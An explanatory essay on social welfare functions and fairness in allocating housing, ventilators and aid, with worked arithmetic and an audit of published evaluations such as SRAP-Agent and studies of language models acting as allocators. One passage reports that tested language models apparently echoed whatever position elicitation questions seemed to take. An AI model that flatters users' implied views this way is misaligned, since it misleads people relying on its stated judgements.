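The functions in the table don't take group membership into account. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, consider this an advantage because nobody has to decide which groups deserve protection. Using mortgage lending as an example, they argue that lenders who avoid bias are really trying to help people who are already disadvantaged, and that a welfare function does this directly.

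But maximising such a function doesn't generally make the groups equal. In *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024) model the selection of a limited number of people for a benefit such as a loan or a university place, where people in the protected group start off worse. As ε rises, the best policy selects more of them, but the two groups have equal selection rates only at a particular value of ε, if at all. In one scenario, selection would harm a third of the protected group, for example because they can't repay a loan and lose their homes. The best selection rate for that group then approaches two-thirds as ε grows, however many loans are available.

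The office could therefore choose the allocation with one of these functions and still use the gap to check its letting rules.

Liang and Lu describe a version that does use groups. The evaluator averages satisfaction within each group, applies a concave function such as the square root to each average, and weights each result by the group's size. This protects a badly off group, but B and D tie again because their group averages are the same. Liang and Lu also show that most of these methods can be written as a measure of overall success minus a measure of unfairness. For a cap, the unfairness measure is zero inside the limit and infinite outside it.

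### Choosing the degree of inequality aversion

All these functions require choosing a number, such as ε, and the ranking of A and B depends on the choice. One way to choose ε is to ask which trade-offs seem right. In Atkinson's family, a small gain for a person with rating a is worth (b/a)^ε times as much as the same gain for a person with rating b. If Maria is at 3 and Tom at 8, one point for her is worth about 1.6 points for him at ε = 0.5, 2.7 at ε = 1, 7.1 at ε = 2 and 135 at ε = 5. Someone who thinks it absurd to take 100 points from people like Tom to give Maria one has to reject ε = 5. Someone who would take two points but not three should choose an ε between about 0.7 and 1.1.

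Chen and Hooker think such a parameter still lacks a meaning of its own, and would replace it with Δ (delta), a distance in points of satisfaction. People within Δ points of the worst-off person get priority. At Δ = 0 the method maximises the total, and at a large enough Δ it follows leximin. With Δ = 2, the two vulnerable tenants in A get priority because both are at 3, while in D only the tenant at 2 does. The office could ask its tenants how far behind a person has to be to deserve priority, which is easier to answer than how large ε should be.

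#### Surveys and questions

Researchers can also ask the public how averse they are to inequality, but there may be no single number that captures the answer. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Costa-Font and Cowell, which found that people's aversion to inequality falls as their income rises. The paper uses pairs of incomes to illustrate how this could affect choices. A person might prefer two people on $50,000 each to one on $95,000 and one on $25,000, because the person on $25,000 is at risk of poverty. The same person might prefer $190,000 and $50,000 to $100,000 each, because nobody is poor. The second pair of options is the first with every income doubled. No function in Atkinson's family can fit both preferences, because multiplying everyone's income by the same number never changes how the function ranks the options.

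If one number does describe a person's views, a few well-chosen questions can find it. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, work with losses instead of gains. They raise each loss to a power P, average the results and take the P-th root. At P = 1 this is the average loss, and as P grows it approaches the largest loss. If a tenant's loss is their distance from a perfect 10, anyone who prefers B to A has a P above roughly 1.4. Each further question offers a pair of options that divides the remaining range of P. The search needed at most 25 questions, and no more than ten on average.

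The researchers tried the method on four language models, all now dated, including GPT-4.1. In a disaster relief scenario, the models' answers led to a value close to the plain average when the search began at P = 1, but tended to favour the worst-off when it began at the other extreme. The researchers suspect that the models agreed with whatever position the questions seemed to take. An evaluator should therefore run any such survey from both ends, whether the respondents are people or simulated tenants, and distrust the answer if the results differ.

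#### Official weights

Governments start from a different point because they usually measure benefits in money. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes a value of 1 for the elasticity of the marginal utility of consumption, which measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. It also cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. At 1, an extra pound is worth twice as much to a household with £15,000 a year as to one with £30,000. The ratio rises to about 2.5 at 1.3 and about 2.8 at 1.5.

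The Treasury uses this value to compare costs and benefits in different years, not as an official weight for poor households. But analysts can build weights for rich and poor from the same kind of number. The elasticity describes how extra money adds less satisfaction as people get richer, so a housing office should not apply it to satisfaction ratings. Giving extra weight to low ratings is a moral judgement, and the office should defend it as one.

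Analysts have rarely used weights of any kind. Only five of the 907 analyses from 2016 to 2020 did, all of them British and most of them about policies that transfer income. This may change. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* reports that the new Green Book more strongly encourages analysts to use distributional weights where they are relevant. The UK Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal*, published in May 2026, reviews a method for applying them to transport schemes. It also considers how benefits pass from one market into another. For example, if a new bus route raises nearby rents, landlords may end up with some of the benefit that analysts credited to poor passengers.

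### When resources are very scarce

So far the inequality aversion has stayed the same in all circumstances, but hospitals' priorities change with circumstances. In normal times doctors often treat the sickest patients first, whereas New York State's 2015 guidelines for a flu pandemic aimed to save as many lives as possible by giving ventilators to the patients most likely to be saved by them.

Echenique and colleagues model this change. Suppose a planner protects the worst-off when society's score is at least 40%. A lower score counts as a crisis, and the planner then maximises the average. One ventilator is available for two patients. Without it, one has a 10% chance of survival and the other 50%, and the ventilator would double either chance. If the planner maximises the average, the stronger patient gets the ventilator and the score is the average chance, 55%. This is not a crisis, so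 the rule requires protecting the weaker patient. If the planner does that, the score is the worst chance, 20%. This is a crisis, so the rule requires maximising the average.

Their solution is to require the score that sets the planner's priorities to be the score that results from them. In the simplest version, the score s is a mixture of the mean survival chance and the lowest one:

s = (1 − s) × mean + s × lowest, which gives s = mean / (1 + mean − lowest)

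The mean dominates when s is low, and the worst-off patient matters more when s is high. Suppose there are 60 ventilators and 100 patients with the same two levels of survival chance.

| Vulnerable patients | Who gets ventilators first | Expected survivors | Lowest chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Vulnerable patients | 72 | 20% | 0.474 |
| 10 | Stronger patients | 76 | 10% | 0.458 |
| 30 | Vulnerable patients | 56 | 20% | 0.412 |
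| 30 | Stronger patients | 68 | 10% | 0.430 |

The planner should treat the vulnerable patients first if there are 10 of them and the stronger patients first if there are 30. The two policies tie at 20. A ventilator raises the expected number of survivors by 0.1 if it goes to a vulnerable patient and by 0.5 if it goes to a stronger one, so giving priority to the vulnerable reduces the expected number of survivors by four in the first case and twelve in the second. In both cases, it raises the lowest chance of survival from 10% to 20%. Echenique and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists for any supply of ventilators and that it rises as the supply grows.

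The result depends on using the lowest chance as the measure of fairness. If there were 70 vulnerable patients and 60 ventilators, at least ten vulnerable patients would go without, so the lowest chance would stay at 10% and treating the other 60 would add no benefit in the model. But the gap between group averages would narrow with every vulnerable patient treated. A hospital that adopted the model would be deciding that helping only some of a large vulnerable group doesn't count as fairness.

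Echenique and colleagues also describe the opposite pattern, in which concern for the worst-off grows as conditions get worse. For example, during the 1997 Asian financial crisis, the Indonesian government gave scholarships to the poorest students to keep them in school. Their mathematics covers both patterns but doesn't determine which one suits a housing office that loses half its budget.

### When the effects build up over time

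The comparison of A and B covers a single moment, but a policy that lowers the total this year may raise it later. Wu, Abebe and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics*, study a planner who can help a fixed number of people in each period. People who get help become better off, and those who don't tend to become worse off through setbacks such as accidents or lost jobs. People who are already doing well gain at least as much from help as the poor do, and lose no more from setbacks. In each period, the planner can help the worst-off, the people who will gain the most, or the people who are already doing best.

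Suppose ten households have different incomes and the planner can help four each year. Help adds £1,500 to a very poor household's income and up to £2,400 to a rich one's. Without help, a very poor household loses £900 a year and a rich one loses £300.

A planner who seeks the largest immediate gain tends to keep helping the same four households. Their incomes eventually rise by £2,400 a year, while the incomes of the other six fall by £900 a year. The average change is (4 × 2,400 − 6 × 900)/10, or £420 a year. A planner who always helps the poorest lifts all ten households to the level where setbacks are small, and the long-run average change is (4 × 2,400 − 6 × 300)/10, or £780 a year. This planner also ends up with the higher total, although in the early years the money goes to households that gain less from it.

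The result holds only if the budget is large enough to keep everyone's welfare from declining over time. The share of people helped in each period must exceed the largest loss divided by the sum of the largest loss and the smallest gain. Here that threshold is 900/(900 + 1,500), or 37.5%, and the planner helps 40%. Wu and colleagues also prove that when resources are too scarce for any policy to prevent decline for everyone, a planner who looks for the largest gain does better in the long run. When the budget is large enough, helping people at random does about as well as helping the poorest, but takes longer to reach the same level.

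The researchers ran simulations that started from real American household incomes but used made-up sizes for the gains and losses. Helping the poorest produced lower welfare than the alternative at first and higher welfare after a few hundred steps. The steps have no fixed length, so this could mean years or several lifetimes. The model lets welfare grow without limit, which suits income better than a rating that stops at 10.

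The housing office can't conclude from these results that B will eventually have a higher total than A, but they give it a reason to find out how much tenants lose in a year without help and how much help adds for people at different levels. Wu and colleagues suggest estimating both from small pilot schemes or from surveys that follow the same people over time.

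## Checking a published evaluation of housing policies

SRAP-Agent, a public housing simulation that Ji and colleagues published in 2024, gives each policy a total satisfaction score and a fairness score, so an evaluator can check the scoring step by step. Language models played 51 applicants for 28 homes. The researchers tested different rules, such as how applicants queue and how the office divides homes into categories, then used an algorithm to search for better ones. Newer models have since replaced those in the simulation, but the same questions about its formulas would arise with any model.

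### What the scores describe

Social welfare is the sum of the applicants' satisfaction scores. The vulnerable group is the poorest 20% of applicants by rent budget per head, or about 10 of the 51. The fairness number is the vulnerable group's welfare minus everyone else's, and a higher number counts as fairer.

This definition of the vulnerable group has the clear advantage of using a budget that the office knows before it allocates any homes, so nobody joins or leaves the group because of a rating. But dividing the budget by the number of people puts many large families in the group. A person living alone on a rent budget of £500 a month has £500 per head, while a family of six with £1,500 has £250, though the family doesn't need six times as much space. Total satisfaction then counts each applicant once, so a point for the family of six adds the same amount as a point for the person living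 alone.

The scores in the simulation come from characters played by language models, not from real tenants, and the models may judge a share differently from people. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly. In an earlier experiment, 150 people had each taken the part of one of four pirates and judged ten divisions of a treasure among them. Each model answered the same questions in the same order. The models agreed with the person they were matched to between 55% and 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model tested, agreed 61% of the time, and Phi-4, a much smaller model, agreed most often.

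People and models agreed most when a share was very small or very large. For shares in between, the models were stricter. They mostly accepted a share if no other pirate's share was worth more to them, but their approval fell sharply under weaker standards that people found almost as acceptable. The models also hardly ever made a swap that helped another pirate but left them worse off, while some people did. Accepting or rejecting a share of treasure is very different from rating a flat, so these results don't show how inaccurate SRAP-Agent's scores are. They are still a good reason to have some real applicants rate the same homes before relying on simulated applicants.

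### The highest total

Ji and colleagues compared the policy their search produced with the matching of applicants to homes that has the highest possible total satisfaction. That matching scored 485.9 and the optimised policy scored 427.6, or 88% of the maximum. The maximum is a useful upper limit, although no housing office could find such a matching in practice, because it would need to know how satisfied every applicant would be with every home.

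The matching also had 511 pairs in which the larger family got the smaller home, compared with 221.5 under the optimised policy (the half suggests an average over several runs). This can happen because total satisfaction rises whenever a flat goes to the person who gives it the highest score, and a single person may score a large flat as highly as a family of five would. The optimised policy gave up about 58 points of satisfaction and avoided about 290 of these reversed pairs, or about five for each point.

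The count of reversed pairs is a sensible measure to use alongside the total because it compares floor space and family size, so differences in how applicants use a rating scale can't affect it. But it treats all reversals alike. A family of five with 59 square metres paired with a family of four with 60 counts as one reversal, and so does a family of five with 30 square metres paired with a single person with 90. The count also includes pairs in which the larger family chose the smaller home because it was cheaper or closer to work.

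Before using these figures, a reader also needs to look up how the pairs were counted, how satisfaction was scored, and how many homes were allocated. Twenty-eight housed families can form only 28 × 27 / 2 = 378 different pairs, so the count of 511 may include applicants without a home, count each pair twice, or come from a run with more homes. If satisfaction ran from 0 to 10, the 28 housed applicants could contribute at most 280 points to the total of 485.9, and the 23 who got nothing would have to average about 9. That is implausible for people who had just been refused a home, so the scale must be longer or the number of homes larger.

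### One result with two meanings

Ji and colleagues also compared policies with and without priority for the vulnerable group. Priority raised the fairness number in six of eight comparisons. This is weak evidence of an effect, because if priority made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, the number would still go up in six or more of the eight about one time in seven.

The comparisons also show the change in welfare. In one of them, welfare changed by −10.9 while the fairness number changed by +2.567. Whether the policy helped the vulnerable while lowering total satisfaction, as these numbers suggest, depends on how the program calculated the fairness number.

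The printed formula subtracts one group's total from the other's. Let V be the change in the vulnerable group's total and O the change in the total of everyone else. Then

V + O = −10.9 and V − O = 2.567

Adding the two equations gives 2V = −8.333, so V is about −4.2 and O is about −6.7. Both groups lost, and the fairness number rose only because the others lost more in total, which is levelling down.

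The vulnerable group lost 4.2 points across 10 people, or 0.42 each, while the other group lost 6.7 points across 41 people, or 0.16 each. On average, the vulnerable group therefore fell a quarter of a point further behind, even though the fairness number improved.

If the program instead averaged the scores in each group before subtracting, the second equation becomes

V/10 − O/41 = 2.567

With O = −10.9 − V, this gives V = 18.5 and O = −29.4.

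| How the program calculated fairness | Vulnerable group's change | Change per person | Others' change | Change per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of group totals | −4.2 | −0.42 | −6.7 | −0.16 |
| Difference of group averages | +18.5 | +1.85 | −29.4 | −0.72 |

On the second reading, the policy did what its designers wanted. Each vulnerable applicant gained nearly two points, and each of the others lost less than one. So the two published figures can't show whether the policy helped the people it was for or harmed everyone on average.

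The reading also affects whether chance could explain the change. Suppose each applicant's score varies by about 2 points from one run of the simulation to the next. The difference of totals would then typically shift by about 20 points between two runs of the same policy, so chance could easily produce a rise of 2.6. The difference of averages would shift by only about 1 point, so a rise of 2.6 would be unlikely to come from chance alone.

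A reader can check in two ways whether the published fairness number is a difference of totals or of averages. The first is to look at the level of the number instead of its change. If 51 applicants shared 428 points equally, the difference of totals would be about −260 and the difference of averages would be 0, so a published level in the hundreds suggests totals and a level of a few points suggests averages. The second is to run the code, which Ji and colleagues have released, on a case with a known answer. For the ten tenants in allocation A, the code should return −58 if it subtracts totals and −5 if it subtracts averages. This takes a few minutes and is worth doing for any evaluation with published code, because the code doesn't always match the formula in the paper.

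Until someone has done that, readers can check the other comparisons with a quick test. If the program uses totals, the vulnerable group gained only when the two published changes add up to more than zero. If it uses averages, the same test applies after the change in welfare is divided by 41. In the worked example the sums are −8.3 and +2.3.

### What the weights reward

SRAP-Agent searches for better policies with a genetic algorithm, which scores a batch of policies, keeps the best, combines and alters them, and scores the new batch. After many rounds, the remaining policies have whatever features raise the score, including any the designers didn't mean to reward. The weights in the score therefore matter more here than in an evaluation that compares four fixed options.

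When the search aims at fairness, the printed weights on welfare and on the fairness number are 5 and 5. They look balanced. With V and O now standing for the two groups' total satisfaction, and fairness calculated as printed, those two terms add up to

5(V + O) + 5(V − O) = 10V

The satisfaction of the 41 other applicants has dropped out. A policy that made all of them miserable would score no lower on these two terms together, provided the vulnerable group's total stayed the same. Only other terms in the score could protect them.

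With group averages, the same weights have almost the opposite effect:

5(V + O) + 5(V/10 − O/41) = 5.5V + 4.88O

A point for a vulnerable applicant is now worth about 1.13 points for anyone else, so a search that was supposed to favour fairness would behave almost like one that maximised the total. In the comparison above, with weights of 5 and 5, the policy's score changes by 5 × (−10.9) + 5 × 2.567, or about −42, so the search would reject the policy even if each vulnerable applicant had gained nearly two points.

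Many programs rescale their measures before weighting them, so that measures with large numbers don't dominate. If this one does, the terms no longer cancel, but the result may be worse. Suppose the program divides each measure by its range across the candidate policies, which is 60 points for welfare, 30 for the difference of totals and 3 for the difference of averages. The table shows how many points for other applicants would then count as much as one point for a vulnerable applicant.

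| Fairness calculated from | Measures used as they are | Measures rescaled first |
|---|---|---|
| Group totals | Others' points count for nothing | Others' losses raise the score |
| Group averages | 1.13 | 5.9 |

In the top right cell, V has a weight of 5/60 + 5/30 = 0.25 and O has a weight of 5/60 − 5/30, or about −0.08. The search would then favour policies that reduce the satisfaction of 41 people without raising anyone else's. These ranges are invented, but the sign of O's weight depends only on whether the difference of totals varies less than welfare. In the comparison above, the difference of totals changed by 2.6 while welfare changed by 10.9.

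So weights of 5 and 5 are compatible with ignoring most applicants, nearly ignoring fairness, giving strong priority to the vulnerable, or punishing everyone else. As with λ, the evaluator should publish the exchange rate along with the weights.

### Language models as the housing office

In SRAP-Agent, the models play applicants, and written rules determine who gets a home. Other researchers have asked the models to do the allocating in the office's place.

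Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, gave three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) lists of how much each person valued each item and asked them to share out the items fairly, without defining "fairly". The cases had two to ten people and up to five items per person, and the researchers generated 200 for each setting.

The evaluation measured total satisfaction as a share of the highest possible total. Its fairness standard was envy-freeness up to one good, which holds if nobody would prefer another person's bundle to their own once one item is removed from the other bundle. A score of 35% means that someone values their own bundle only 35% as much as another person's, even after the best item is removed from the other person's bundle.

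| Allocator | Total, as a share of the maximum | Envy-freeness up to one good |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 17% |
| Highest product of satisfactions | 86% | 100% |

The last row shows an ordinary algorithm that maximises the Nash product. It gives up some total satisfaction but always meets the fairness standard.

Maximizing the total of people's satisfaction and maximizing the product can lead to different allocations. For example, Ann values three items at 9, 8 and 7, and Ben values the same items at 6, 5 and 4. Giving Ann everything produces the highest total, 24. Giving Ben the first item and Ann the other two produces the highest product, 15 × 6 = 90, with a total of 21. Ben gets nothing under the first method because he values every item less than Ann does. As the researchers let people's overall values differ more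 in this way, the models' allocations became less fair, while the totals stayed high.

Cookson and colleagues conclude that models asked to be fair put total satisfaction first. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation, because giving each item to whoever has the highest number is an easy rule to follow, and the researchers told the models to reply with the allocation alone, without reasoning. Claude and Gemini reached higher totals when the prompt listed everybody's values item by item, which makes the highest number easier to spot. The layout should not have mattered if the models had been acting on a settled view of fairness.

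Other changes to the prompt also help to distinguish between the explanations. Calling the items heirlooms for siblings or machines for company teams made little difference. Defining the fairness standard and asking the models to meet it raised their fairness scores, but the scores still fell as people's overall values diverged. Describing the same task as a mathematical puzzle, with no mention of fairness or sharing, stopped the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini from falling, but Claude still favoured total satisfaction. All three did better on real cases from Spliddit, a website for dividing goods, where everyone has the same 1,000 points to spread over the items.

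An office that can write its goal as a formula hardly needs a language model to allocate homes, since the Nash algorithm already meets the standard every time. Cookson and colleagues suggest that a model would be more useful for reading what applicants have written, identifying homes that would serve the same purpose or numbers that were probably mistyped, and passing the corrected information to an ordinary algorithm.

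#### Twenty models as mayor

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested how language models allocate tasks over time. They told each of 20 models that it was the mayor of a small town and had to assign factual questions and mathematics problems to 12 residents, played by smaller language models of varying ability. Residents earned a commission for every task they received, whether or not they answered correctly, so each task was a benefit as well as work. If a resident failed, the mayor could give the task to someone else. The researchers built 63 sequences of 50 tasks, chosen so that the same residents tended to be good at all the tasks in a sequence, which always gave the mayor a reason to keep choosing those few.

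The evaluation measured efficiency as correct answers divided by computing cost, and equality as one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each resident received. The final score multiplies the two. The evaluation also scored some simple rules that involve no model.

| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
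| Rule: one of the most efficient residents | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Rule: a resident at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

No model beat the first two rules, and 15 of the 20 scored below random choice. Every model was more efficient but less equal than random choice. Models that people rate highly in conversation did no better. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-High, which were near the top of a popular chatbot ranking, had two of the three lowest scores.

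Shi and colleagues describe the models as strongly utilitarian, but the figures only partly support this. The models did concentrate tasks on a few residents, but an allocator that maximized only output should have come close to the second rule's 122, and the most efficient model reached 69. Poor information about who was good at the work seems to explain some of the shortfall. The mayor saw each resident's results on standard tests at the start, and the weakest models kept assigning tasks by those results. The correlation between residents' initial ratings and the number of tasks they received was 0.80 for GPT-5-High and 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3-0324.

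Calling the efficiency measure "utilitarian" could also mislead, because it adds up the town's output, while the benefit to the residents is the commission. The number of commissions is roughly fixed, apart from second attempts, so their total hardly depends on who gets them. A housing evaluation could make the same mistake by reporting rent collected per pound spent as if it were tenants' satisfaction.

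The final score can be high even when equality is low. Shi and colleagues multiply equality by efficiency so that no allocator can score well by sacrificing one of them. But the second rule has the lowest equality score in the table, 0.25, and still beats every model because its efficiency is high enough to compensate. Multiplying prevents a good final score only when equality or efficiency is close to zero.

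Small changes to the instructions affected the results. Limiting the mayor's explanations to a single sentence made the tasks less equally spread for eight of the nine models tested, while efficiency rose for five and fell for four. Promising the mayor a reward for equal shares and threatening a penalty for unequal ones each raised equality by 0.08 on average across ten models. The promise lowered efficiency by about 7 points and the threat by about 6. Appeals to fairness as a value had less than half as much effect on equality.

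All 20 models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but the test is easy to repeat. An office considering a model to allocate homes should settle the wording of its instructions in advance, run the same cases through a simple rule such as "whoever has waited longest", and publish the group averages for both.
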